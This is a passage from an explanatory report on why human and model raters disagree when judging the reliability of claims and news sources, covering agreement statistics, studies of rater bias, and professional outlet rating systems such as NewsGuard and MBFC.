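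Rating scales add another difficulty, because raters can use the same numbers differently. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, had two people rate 180 passages that language models wrote when asked for misleading stories about recent events. The raters saw the topic and the text, but not which model wrote it. They answered "How trustworthy would this claim feel to an average reader?" on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning "acceptably trustworthy".

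One rater's average score was 3.53 and the other's was 2.75, so the typical passage was acceptable to one and not to the other. The two gave the same score 46.1% of the time. Weighted kappa, which here penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores, was 0.392. Lowering all of the generous rater's scores by the same amount would not remove the disagreement, because the two differed mainly in the middle and upper parts of the scale. The question also asked them to predict other people's reactions, so two raters who found a passage equally believable could still score it differently if one thought the average reader was more gullible.

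In the same study, two people compared 200 pairs of passages and, for each pair, chose the passage that would seem more trustworthy or called it a tie. They agreed on 174 pairs (87%), with a kappa of 0.786. Comparing passages this way didn't require them to agree on how trustworthy a passage must be to count as acceptable.

Agreement can also be close to zero. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, describes an experiment in which online workers rated the truthfulness of statements that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Alpha across all the statements was between 0.02 and 0.08, barely better than chance.

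### When raters agree and are wrong

Disagreement limits how accurate two raters can be on average, but agreement doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. If every source in the worked example is either reliable or unreliable, one rater must be wrong each time they disagree. The 15 disagreements therefore mean at least 15 errors in 200 labels, so the raters' average accuracy can't be above 92.5%. Kappa and alpha would be the same whether both raters were right about all of the other 85 sources or wrong about all of them.

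Raters who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. If two raters had checked chatbots' advice about the invented Swedish disease against the texts planted online, they could have agreed that the disease was real. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of an event can also share a prejudice and both be wrong.

Raters from a narrow pool are more likely to make the same mistakes, and James warns that similar experts may agree with each other while amplifying their shared biases. If agreement among GopherCite's raters were high, for example, that would be partly because DeepMind chose people who already agreed with its researchers.

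Researchers can also get high agreement by removing the hard part of the question. GopherCite's rule that Wikipedia is always correct left raters no reason to disagree about whether to trust it. Merging labels can have a similar effect. Kanaan and colleagues had two people independently sort 60 of their passages as true, unverifiable, misleading or false, and kappa was 0.151. On the simpler question of whether a passage was problematic, kappa was a perfect 1, because all the disagreements were between "true" and "unverifiable", neither of which counted as problematic. Yet a rater choosing between those two labels has to find a source for the claim and decide whether to believe it.

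Even raters who agree on most items can produce very different results if their disagreements concern a rare label. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, examined 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three model raters agreed 87.7% of the time on whether the video supported the claim, but the share of claims rated unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7% depending on how strict the rater was. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, mainly because it more readily called claims overstated.

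The researchers also had two people label the same 49 claims. The two agreed on 87.8% of them, which the researchers considered high enough to have only one person label each further claim. GPT-5.2 matched one person's labels 82.4% of the time and the other's 94.1% of the time. The two people had labelled different sets of claims, so the difference may be because one set was harder, or because one person was stricter and 49 shared claims were too few to show it.

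## Why do careful raters disagree about the same source?

Kappa and alpha measure how much raters disagree, but not why. Suppose one rater calls the KidsHealth page on coffee reliable and another calls it unreliable. One may have made a slip, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong label. They may have found different evidence, or applied different criteria to the same evidence. They may have started with different amounts of trust in KidsHealth. The task may also be ambiguous, so that they are answering different questions.

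Each cause should leave its own traces.

| Cause | How it might arise with the KidsHealth page | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater overlooks the word "usually" | The rater gives a different label when asked again |
| Different evidence | Only one rater has read James's review | They agree once both have read the same pages |
| Different criteria | One rater wants links to research, while the other wants advice that matches official guidance | They give different reasons and still disagree after reading the same pages |
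| Different prior trust | One rater has relied on the site for years, while the other has never heard of it | They disagree less when researchers hide the site's name |
| Ambiguous task | One rater judges the page, while the other judges the publisher | They agree once the question says which to judge |

Criteria and prior trust are easy to confuse. A criterion is a view about what makes any source reliable, while prior trust is a belief about one source. Two raters who both judge sources by reputation can still disagree about KidsHealth's reputation, and hiding the site's name would affect both raters' judgments.

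Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, drew up a similar list from 132 publications and ten interviews: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. They argue that labelling problems that look alike in the results often need different remedies. Their list has no separate entry for raters seeing different evidence, which matters more in fact-checking because raters often do their own searches.

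Slips are mostly random, whereas differences in criteria or trust make the same raters disagree in the same direction repeatedly. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, uses this distinction to separate noise from what a model could learn about raters. The distinction also lets researchers test for slips, because averaging many ratings removes random mistakes but leaves systematic differences.

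### Scientists and journalists on the same articles

In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 81 people each rate the credibility of the same 50 popular articles about climate and the environment, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The raters were 49 students from journalism and media schools, 26 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork, three climate scientists and three journalists. The researchers chose climate because scientists largely agree about it, so disagreements between raters were less likely to come from an unsettled scientific question.

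Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 among the students, 0.48 among the freelancers, 0.75 among the scientists and 0.83 among the journalists. The two expert groups' average ratings correlated at 0.77, where 1 means they ranked the articles in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

The researchers then averaged the ratings of random samples of students or freelancers. With 15 raters, the average correlated at about 0.87 with the journalists' ratings but only 0.72 with the scientists'. Using 25 raters didn't raise the correlation with the scientists' ratings.

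A rough calculation shows that random error alone can't explain a gap this large. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the consistency of an average of *k* raters as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the consistency of a single rater. Using alpha for *r* gives about 0.93 for 15 crowd raters and 0.90 for the three scientists. If only random error separated the two groups, their averages would correlate at about 0.91 (the square root of 0.93 × 0.90), well above the actual 0.72. For the journalists, the same calculation gives an expected correlation of 0.93, much closer to the actual 0.87.

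The experts could explain their ratings, and did so 147 out of 300 times. Journalists mostly cited the outlet's reputation. Scientists most often cited the evidence in the article, such as studies and quotations from experts, and they mentioned accuracy more than journalists did. These differences were larger for articles on which the two groups disagreed more.

All three journalists gave a BBC News article 5 out of 5, while all three scientists gave it 3. One journalist wrote that its credibility was "enhanced by association with BBC brand". The scientists objected to misleading images and to the word "hothouse" in the headline, and one thought the word suggested a runaway warming that can't happen on Earth.

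The scientists were sometimes more lenient than the journalists. They rated an article in the Daily Wire, a right-leaning outlet, 1.67 points higher on average. The article described an academic study, and one scientist called it "reasonable reporting on a study that has some issues". The journalists complained that it had no original reporting, and one of them held the site's earlier articles against it.

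Scientists and journalists could mean different things by the same word. Scientists who discussed impartiality mostly meant a neutral tone, while journalists were more likely to mean that the article gave both sides. Some scientists also marked down short news reports for offering no insight, while the journalists considered a concise report good journalism. The rating scale didn't specify whether a credible article also had to be insightful, so this disagreement was partly about what the task required.

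These findings come from three experts per group and a single topic. One of the scientists had a background in social science and agreed less with the other two than they did with each other, so a different set of three scientists could have changed the results noticeably. The journalists were not science journalists, who might have checked the evidence more like the scientists did.

The high alphas also depended on having very different outlets in the collection. Among the 24 articles from politically centrist outlets, alpha was only 0.14 for the journalists and 0.33 for the scientists. The journalists rated most of these articles highly, which tends to lower alpha. Much of the journalists' overall alpha of 0.83 probably came from agreeing that some kinds of outlet are more credible than others, which is easier than choosing between two articles in similar newspapers.

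Politics and education made little difference to how closely raters agreed with the experts. Among students and freelancers, Democrats came closer to the experts than Republicans or independents. Raters with a four-year or community college degree were slightly further from the experts than those with a graduate degree, but raters with less education than either were, if anything, slightly closer to the journalists. In the combined data, political leaning and education each had an effect size (Cohen's *f*²) of 0.02, the conventional threshold for a small effect. Climate change divides American parties, so the political difference might disappear or reverse on another subject.

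### Trusting the speaker

The journalists may have relied on reputation because they use it as a criterion, because they already trusted the outlets, or both. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone could see where each article came from. To do that, researchers would have to show some raters the BBC article without the BBC's name, and also ask the scientists what they thought of the BBC. If the scientists trusted the BBC as much as the journalists did, the groups would differ only in how much weight they gave that trust.

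*The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence that feelings about a speaker affect ratings. The researchers collected 2,200 ratings of political statements from American crowd workers, who also reported how much they liked each speaker, and compared the ratings with professional fact-checkers' verdicts. Workers tended to rate a statement as truer than the fact-checkers did if they liked the speaker, and as less true if they disliked the speaker. The correlation was 0.25, so liking accounted for only about 6% of the variation in errors. Some of that correlation may arise because people warm to a speaker whose statement they believe.

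The researchers found no evidence that workers were too generous to statements from their own party, which they had expected from hints in earlier data. Workers were too generous overall, by an average of 0.33 on a scale of errors from −2 to 2. This kind of bias lowers accuracy without causing disagreement. More confident workers also tended to make larger errors (a correlation of 0.20), which is a problem for any project that settles disagreements by deferring to whoever is most certain.

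People often share a level of trust in a whole type of source before they read any particular one. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, asked non-experts to rate the credibility of sources that contradicted each other. The raters called 139 of 147 government sources reliable or very reliable, but only 15 of 90 social media sources. They rated nearly all mainstream news sources neutral or better, which the researchers attributed to the outlets' popularity. Raters from a country where people distrust the government might reverse some of these ratings, and such differences can persist even when everyone reads the same evidence.

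There is less research comparing countries. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans and people from other countries tried to identify fake news about South Africa written by a language model, then ticked what had influenced their judgments. South Africans cited checking against other news more than twice as often as the others, and quotations from identified sources about twice as often. Quotations were a poor guide, since both groups cited them more often when their judgments were wrong than when they were right. The South Africans were judging news about their own country, so the difference may come from what each group already knew as much as from any national habit of judging sources.

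### Splitting truthfulness into parts

If raters disagree because they weigh qualities differently, they should agree more when each quality has its own question. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) used separate questions for 180 American and Australian political statements that professionals had already checked. Ten crowd workers rated each statement's overall truthfulness and seven dimensions of it: correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, the speaker's trustworthiness and informativeness. A worker could therefore rate a statement as correct and its speaker as untrustworthy, two judgements that a single label combines.

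The researchers report that the dimensions capture independent information, so one overall score loses some of what workers think. But when Draws and colleagues repeated the task with new workers, agreement was low on every dimension. Workers weighting the dimensions differently therefore can't fully explain their disagreement. They may also have interpreted the dimensions differently, since "neutrality" is hardly clearer than "truthfulness".

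The questions also didn't fully separate trust in the speaker from the other qualities. Workers who liked a speaker tended to give higher ratings on every dimension, including how comprehensible the statement was.

Bhuiyan and colleagues also asked narrower questions. Their students and freelancers agreed fairly well on how emotional an article's title was (alphas of 0.47 and 0.52), but far less on whether the title represented the article (0.16 and 0.19). Yet the averaged ratings of representativeness matched the experts' credibility ratings better than the ratings of emotion did, so a project that kept only the questions with high agreement would have dropped its most useful one.

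In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), three raters judged whether titles were deceptive and whether articles were biased. The correlations between pairs of raters were 0.90 to 0.92 for deceptive titles but 0.66 to 0.82 for bias. Some questions leave more room for interpretation than others. A generally careless rater can't explain the lower agreement on bias, because the same three people answered both questions.

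### Different evidence and unclear questions

Raters who search separately may not see the same pages. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), people labelled claims and recorded the passage behind each judgement. Two others then relabelled 50 of the claims using the same passages, and all three labels matched for 94% of them. That agreement is high, but the new raters, like WebGPT's, saw only evidence already picked for them. To measure how much disagreement comes from searching, researchers would need to have some raters search separately and others judge the same claims from a shared passage.

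Raters who read the same passage can still disagree about how strong the evidence has to be. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes evidence that contradicts part of a claim. One person may label the claim refuted and another may say there is not enough evidence, depending on how strictly they interpret "sufficient contradiction". In the coffee example, a rater has to decide whether the extra caffeine in filter coffee is enough to make "a cup or two" inaccurate.

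Raters sometimes disagree about whether a statement can be checked at all. For *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking facts in conversations, people relabelled answers from existing datasets. The new labels differed from the old ones for 26.4% of the answers. In 86.7% of those cases, the new raters thought the answer couldn't be verified, while the original dataset treated it as verifiable. Better evidence wouldn't resolve most of these disagreements, because the two groups differed on which statements can be checked.

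Doctors rating chatbots' health answers disagreed more when the user's question was unclear. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether the answers met written criteria. Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or left out important context, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Doctors can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that an answer should admit it, but they have to guess at missing facts about the patient. However, these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

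The form of the task can also change which items people disagree about. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 conversations, each with two chatbot replies. In one version of the task, the students scored each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better reply and said how much better it was. Two students labelled each conversation, and the same two did both versions at different times.

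The students agreed to a similar degree when giving scores (weighted kappa of 0.48) and when making choices (0.43), but the items they disagreed on most were mostly different in the two tasks. The overlap was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no shared items) to 1 (identical sets). When small language models did the labelling, the items they disagreed on most had an overlap of less than 0.07 with the students'. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends largely on the task and on who does it.

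The results are evidence against the idea that a fixed set of difficult items causes most disagreement. They are weaker evidence that the form of the task affects disagreement, because students' random mistakes would also fall on different items each time, even if the task never changed. The students didn't repeat either version, so the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The students were also surprisingly inconsistent with themselves. A student's scores and choices favoured the same reply, or neither, 60% of the time. Two students doing the same version agreed 54% of the time on scores and 59% on choices. The difference is clearer in weighted kappa, which was 0.50 for the same student across versions and about 0.40 for two students doing the same version. The researchers had deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student could have valued accuracy one day and politeness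 another.

### Is it mostly carelessness?

Slips are common enough that they could explain some disagreements. In *CAAFC* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, people chose the stronger of two pieces of evidence and then had to label a claim using only that piece. Some gave a label that contradicted the evidence they had just chosen.

Published datasets contain similar mistakes. *DeepFact* (2026) re-examined 29 cases in which a model's verdict differed from the label in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. In 12 cases, the abstract didn't support the label. Experts reassessed the other 17 without knowing which verdict was the model's. They weren't confident enough to settle seven, and sided with the model in four of the remaining ten. Cases where a good model disagrees with a label are more likely than most to contain mistakes, so the error rate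 across the whole dataset is probably much lower. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the seven cases the experts left unsettled.

Crowd workers clicking at random are unlikely to have caused most of the disagreement. Draws and colleagues used quality checks to catch careless workers, and those who passed still agreed little. Workers' scores on a short test of reflective thinking also had no detectable relation to the size of their errors. But the checks would have missed workers who were only occasionally careless. Crowd workers also have more reason to rush than experts do, and in the data from *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, the groups with larger errors generally worked faster.

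Raters often know when a case is difficult. In *VeriTrail* (2025), they could mark a label as uncertain, and agreement between raters (alpha) was only 0.38 on claims that at least one rater had marked. People who misread a page or click the wrong button usually don't notice, which suggests that much of this disagreement had another cause. When the researchers reviewed the disputed claims, they found both errors and reasonable differences of interpretation.

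Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied comparisons of chatbot answers in general, and argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than rater error. They sorted disagreements from two datasets by apparent cause. The length of the answers played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%.

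This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers inferred the causes from the requests and answers, and their list of ten causes has no category for mistakes by raters. The closest category, "errors" (14% and 24%), covers mistakes in the chatbots' answers. It doesn't distinguish raters who missed a mistake from raters who noticed it and didn't mind.

People also disagree about which disagreements are mistakes. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), two people judged whether the reasoning of automated fact-checkers was correct and whether each case was debatable. They initially agreed only 52.4% of the time. In 106 cases, they gave opposite verdicts on the reasoning but both said the case was unambiguous, so each could reasonably have thought the other was being careless.

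A few unusual raters explained little of the disagreement among the doctors that Borgohain and Mariathas studied. Consistent differences in how strict the doctors were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. These results don't rule out differences in criteria or trust, because two doctors who rely on different medical guidelines could approve the same share of answers while disagreeing about which ones to approve.

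Another 81.8% of the variation was specific to individual cases or due to chance, and the researchers couldn't separate the two because no doctor had judged the same case twice. In a study they cite, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Changing one's mind about a borderline biopsy or a parenting website isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Fact-checking projects could measure how often raters change their minds by having them judge some sources twice, a few weeks apart, using the same pages.

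## Do professional ratings of news outlets supply a common standard?

A project could give all of its raters the same list of scores instead of having each rater judge a website from scratch. Several organisations publish outlet ratings, which are scores for a whole publisher or web domain. NewsGuard's product page, *News Reliability Ratings*, advertises scores for more than 35,000 sources and names AI companies among the customers. Raters who looked up the same score would at least agree about the outlet. But different organisations might score that outlet differently, and a good score doesn't guarantee that a particular page is accurate.

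### How two organisations turn criteria into a score

NewsGuard employs trained journalists to check each site against nine criteria. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, assigns each criterion a fixed number of points, and a site gets all or none of them. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the journalist asks the site's owner for comment. A senior editor and the company's two chief executives review every rating before publication.

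Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a website that Dave Van Zandt owns and edits, with help from researchers and volunteers. According to MBFC's *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet. They score the outlet from 0 to 10 (worst) in four categories, and a weighted average of the scores determines its rating for factual reporting.

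| What counts | NewsGuard (points out of 100) | MBFC (share of the factual reporting score) |
|---|---|---|
| False content | 22 | 40%, mostly a count of failed fact checks |
| Sourcing | 18, together with fair presentation | 25% |
| Corrections | 12.5 | No share, but corrected errors don't count as failures |
| Opinion and balance | 12.5, for separating news from opinion and disclosing any point of view | 10%, for balance and unemotional language |
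| Headlines | 10 | No separate share |
| Openness about owners, funding, editors and authors | 17.5 | 25%, including location |
| Labelling advertisements | 7.5 | No share |

The two systems treat partisan outlets differently. An openly partisan magazine can get full marks from NewsGuard if it labels its opinions and discloses its political stance, but it would lose points with MBFC for being one-sided.

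NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. A site that failed the two heaviest criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, but passed the other seven would score exactly 60 and be rated "Credible with Exceptions". In practice, it would probably also lose points for uncorrected errors. A site that published nothing false could score only 57.5 if it hid its owners, editors and authors, mixed news with opinion and issued no corrections. Even a site with no errors to correct could fail the corrections criterion, because NewsGuard looks for at least one published correction a year.

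MBFC gives an example of an outlet that scores 4 for failed fact checks, 6 for sourcing, 7 for transparency and 6 for one-sidedness:

0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.10 × 6 = 5.45

This falls in the "Mixed" band, which runs from 4.5 to 6.4. The score for failed fact checks is generally the number of failures in the past five years, up to ten. It ignores how much the outlet publishes, so three failures count the same for a national broadcaster as for a small blog. Under the formula as written, an outlet with ten failures but perfect scores for everything else would get 4.0, which is "Mostly Factual".

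MBFC also publishes a credibility rating, which adds points for political moderation, web traffic and age. Suppose two outlets both rate "High" for factual reporting, which is worth three points. If one is centrist, popular and more than ten years old, it gets nine points in total and "High Credibility", while a new, little-read and clearly left- or right-wing outlet gets four points and "Medium Credibility". A rater who used the credibility rating to choose between them would be judging partly by popularity and politics.

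Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, object that MBFC doesn't explain its weights or its uneven bands. They also argue that counting one-sidedness in the factual score assumes centrist reporting is more factual. That category adds at most one point to the ten-point score, so it often won't change the rating, but it can push an outlet near a boundary into a lower band. Their point about dates may matter more in practice, because MBFC introduced its present scoring system in 2025 and researchers can't safely compare ratings from before and after the change. They found MBFC mentioned in 372 academic papers, and MBFC now cites the same number on its own page as a sign of how widely researchers use it.

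### Similar criteria, different questions

Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022), in *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, compared NewsGuard with the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses the risk of a site carrying disinformation. They used 31 Italian outlets that they had rated for GDI themselves. Twenty outlets passed under both systems and four failed under both. The other seven all passed under NewsGuard and failed under GDI, so GDI was the stricter of the two at the cut-offs used. These counts give 77% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.42.

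The researchers also matched up the two sets of criteria. The systems agreed on whether articles were biased for 30 of the 31 outlets, and on whether headlines were accurate for 29. They agreed on funding for only six, even though anyone can check whether a website names its funders, while bias is a matter of judgement. GDI's funding criterion counts an outlet's sources of revenue, whereas NewsGuard's covers whether the outlet discloses who pays for it, so a newspaper that openly depends on a single owner could do well on NewsGuard's and badly on GDI's. The two assessments also took place at different times and used different articles.

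Openness is also easier to fake than accuracy. Heuer and Glassman's *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* discusses 11 widely recognised criteria and considers six hard to manipulate: a site's content, political alignment, authors, professional standards, sources and reputation. But a site can write an "About" page in an afternoon. NewsGuard gives 25 points for disclosures and advertising labels, enough to lift a site from well below 60 to above it without making any article more accurate. By NewsGuard's count, more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. Some of them may have become more accurate, but a higher score alone doesn't show that.

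### Six sets of ratings compared

A much larger comparison comes from Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. (This is a different Lin from the one who worked on *TruthfulQA*.) They collected six sets of expert ratings, covering 11,520 domains between them, and converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

- NewsGuard, with 8,178 domains
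- MBFC, with 3,216
- Ad Fontes Media, an American company that has at least three analysts of differing politics rate each article, with 283
- eight professional fact-checkers, who said how much they trusted each of 60 domains
- a compilation of existing lists of problematic sites, with 4,767
- the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites

Correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Lin and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation between outlets. This combination, called the first component, explained 68% of the variance. This suggests that the organisations are largely measuring the same thing, which the researchers call domain quality.

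The 68% probably overstates how much the organisations agree. Most domains had ratings from only some of the sets, so the researchers used a program to predict the missing ratings. They ran it with different settings and kept the version with the highest average correlation between sets. They also analysed 16 columns of ratings from the six sources, and some columns were averages of others. The correlations from 0.32 to 0.86 don't have these problems, because they use only the original ratings.

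The sets aren't fully independent either. The Iffy index takes its sites from MBFC's low-credibility list. For the comparison, Lin and colleagues gave a perfect 1 to every domain missing from the index. One of these was whatdoesitmean.com, which MBFC scored 0.11 and the fact-checkers scored 0.00.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts agree because the differences between outlets are real. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues think the agreement reflects shared political assumptions. Both could be partly right, since a site that invents stories will do badly under almost any assumptions, while the rating of a partisan site with a decent record might depend on the rater's assumptions. Lin and colleagues compared ratings only with other ratings, not with a count of each outlet's true and false claims, so their results can't settle the question.

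### The same ranking can produce different labels

A rater who has to decide whether an outlet is reputable needs a cut-off as well as a ranking. Researchers often use NewsGuard's cut-off of 60. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026), for example, describes outlets scoring above 60 as generally trustworthy. When Lin and colleagues applied the equivalent cut-off of 0.60 to other sets of ratings, 80% of the domains rated by fact-checkers fell below it, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes.

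Much of that gap must come from the choice of domains. The 60 domains the fact-checkers rated included 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 that produced fake news, while the free sample from Ad Fontes was mostly better outlets. Comparing scores for the same outlets is fairer.

| Outlet | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
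| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Lin and colleagues give example scores for 12 outlets from Ad Fontes, MBFC and fact-checkers. Across these outlets, the MBFC and fact-checker scores correlate at about 0.70, but with a cut-off of 0.60, six outlets would pass on MBFC's scores and only three on the fact-checkers'. Fox News's three scores are fairly close, yet it would pass only on Ad Fontes' score. The Chicago Tribune would narrowly fail on the fact-checkers' score, although its other two scores are high.

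A lower cut-off for the stricter raters would remove some of these conflicts. At 0.50, the fact-checkers would pass the Chicago Tribune too. But they would fail Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, at any sensible cut-off, because they scored it at 0.03. They were reporting how much they trusted the site, so some may have marked it down for its politics, or because they didn't know it, without having found any errors. A rater who finds a claim on Common Dreams could cite professionals either way, using MBFC's score to call the site reputable or the fact-checkers' score to call it disreputable.

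Researchers also choose different cut-offs for the same scores. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) counts outlets as low-credibility only if NewsGuard scores them 30 or less, so an outlet with 45 falls in neither the low-credibility nor the mainstream group. *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) divides Ad Fontes's scale of 0 to 64 at 40.

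A cut-off can also turn a small change in one score into a large change in the results. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) examined how NewsGuard's ratings had changed since 2019. They repeated an earlier study of the links politicians shared on Twitter, using versions of the database from different years. With the 2024 version, the share of untrustworthy links from the AfD, a far-right German party, roughly doubled, almost entirely because the score of one tabloid's website, Bild, had fallen below the cut-off of 60. Average scores stayed stable, and the researchers recommend using them instead of sorting sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy. Averages work for studying thousands of links, but a rater judging one claim still has to decide whether to believe the page.

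### What an outlet's score leaves out

An outlet's score is an average over articles that may differ greatly. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses NewsGuard to study misinformation, notes that the scores don't measure the accuracy of individual articles. A rater who relied on a low score for the Daily Wire would have rejected the article that one of Bhuiyan and colleagues' climate scientists found reasonable, without reading it. Ad Fontes has more information about this variation because its analysts start by rating individual articles and episodes, 82,300 of them by December 2024, according to its *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*. But anyone who uses only the outlet's average loses that information.

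Low-rated sites often reprint reports from news agencies such as the Associated Press, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. A rater who relied on domain scores would believe such a report on the agency's site but not on the site that reprinted it. The rater could avoid this mistake by finding out where the text first appeared, but that takes longer than looking up a score.

Outlets also change, and their scores can lag behind. Lühring and colleagues found that NewsGuard reviewed each source about every 249 days on average, but that a score changed only about every 570 days. A new owner could transform an outlet well before its next review, though most outlets probably don't change much in eight months. A rater using an old article would need the outlet's score from the time of publication.

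Many of the sources that raters consult aren't news. In the Bluesky study, NewsGuard ratings covered only 16% of posts with links. NewsGuard deliberately doesn't score satire or platforms where users publish with little vetting. For the coffee question, a high score for the medical journal would not show whether James's review is enough to challenge the official advice.

### Wikipedia's list and Science Feedback's average

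English Wikipedia's editors deal with some of these problems in their list of frequently discussed sources, which they started in 2018. The list records what editors concluded in public discussions and sorts sources into categories such as "generally reliable", "marginally reliable" and "generally unreliable", without numerical scores. Editors don't treat a listing as automatic approval or a complete ban. For example, they rejected the Daily Mail for most purposes in 2017 but still allow its use for some statements about itself.

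The editors can limit a verdict to a topic or a period. They consider Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science, but that verdict doesn't extend to its other coverage. They rate the technology site CNET as reliable before October 2020, when a new owner took over, and as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. They reached no consensus on the two years in between. A single score for CNET would be wrong for at least one of these periods.

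These verdicts are more precise than a score, but they come from whichever editors join a discussion, and other editors can reach different conclusions. For example, Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, while English Wikipedia's editors have rejected several Iranian state outlets. The list also mainly covers sources that editors have argued about repeatedly, so a rater may not find an obscure website on it.

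Science Feedback, a non-profit fact-checking organisation, combines many lists into one, the *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which covers 24,118 domains in more than 100 countries. The organisation converts each list to a scale from 0 to 1, averages the results for each domain and recommends sorting the averages into five bands, from "least reliable" to "most reliable".

Many of the conversions involve judgement. Science Feedback starts with 0.875 for a source that Wikipedia's editors call reliable, 0.5 where they reached no consensus and 0.125 for one they call unreliable, then adjusts the number to fit the wording of their comments. It gives a 1 to every university on a list of the world's leading institutions. It also gives a 1 to news outlets that at least half of survey respondents trusted and fewer than a quarter distrusted, so for these outlets it uses perceived credibility as evidence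 of reliability.

Science Feedback also uses fact checks of individual pages. The BBC appears more than 100 times in that data, partly because it publishes so much and partly because its guests don't have to follow its editorial rules. To avoid penalising outlets for being popular, Science Feedback divides each domain's total by its monthly visitors. MBFC doesn't adjust its count of failed fact checks this way, so the same record could score very differently under the two methods. But dividing by visitors also means that a popular site can publish more falsehoods than an obscure one and still get the same score.

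The average also counts the MBFC and Ad Fontes ratings more than once, directly and through the combined ratings of Lin and colleagues, which include both. Averaging can also hide disagreement. An outlet would get 0.4 if all five of its scores were 0.4, but also if two were 1 and three were 0. A rater who sees only the average can't tell whether the experts agreed that the outlet was mediocre or disagreed about whether to trust it.

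## How do language models decide which sources to believe?

Like a human rater, a model rater that searches the web has to decide which pages to believe. In the coffee example, it might have to judge how reliable *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* is, choose between James's review and the NHS page, or work out whether the numbers in the review add up. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

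Most of the tests used models from 2024 and 2025. The newest model named below is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which researchers had tested by June 2026, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

### Rating a named outlet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked models to score news websites from 0 to 1. They updated the work in February 2025 with nine models from 2024: four from OpenAI, including GPT-4o, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 and three of Meta's Llama 3.1. They gave each model only a site's address and allowed it to answer −1 if it had no information about the site. They tested the models on 7,523 sites and compared the scores with the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had compiled.

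On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' scores and 0.79 with each other. If the models' scores had only expert-rated quality in common, two models that each correlated at 0.50 with the experts would correlate at only about 0.25 with each other. The models must therefore share a lot of information, or a lot of mistakes, that the expert ratings don't contain.

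Yang and Menczer hypothesise that a model summarises descriptions of the outlet from its training text, and that different companies train on much the same text. The models' explanations and some of their mistakes are consistent with this. GPT-4o gave Reuters a perfect score, with the explanation that it was well established and widely respected. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials.

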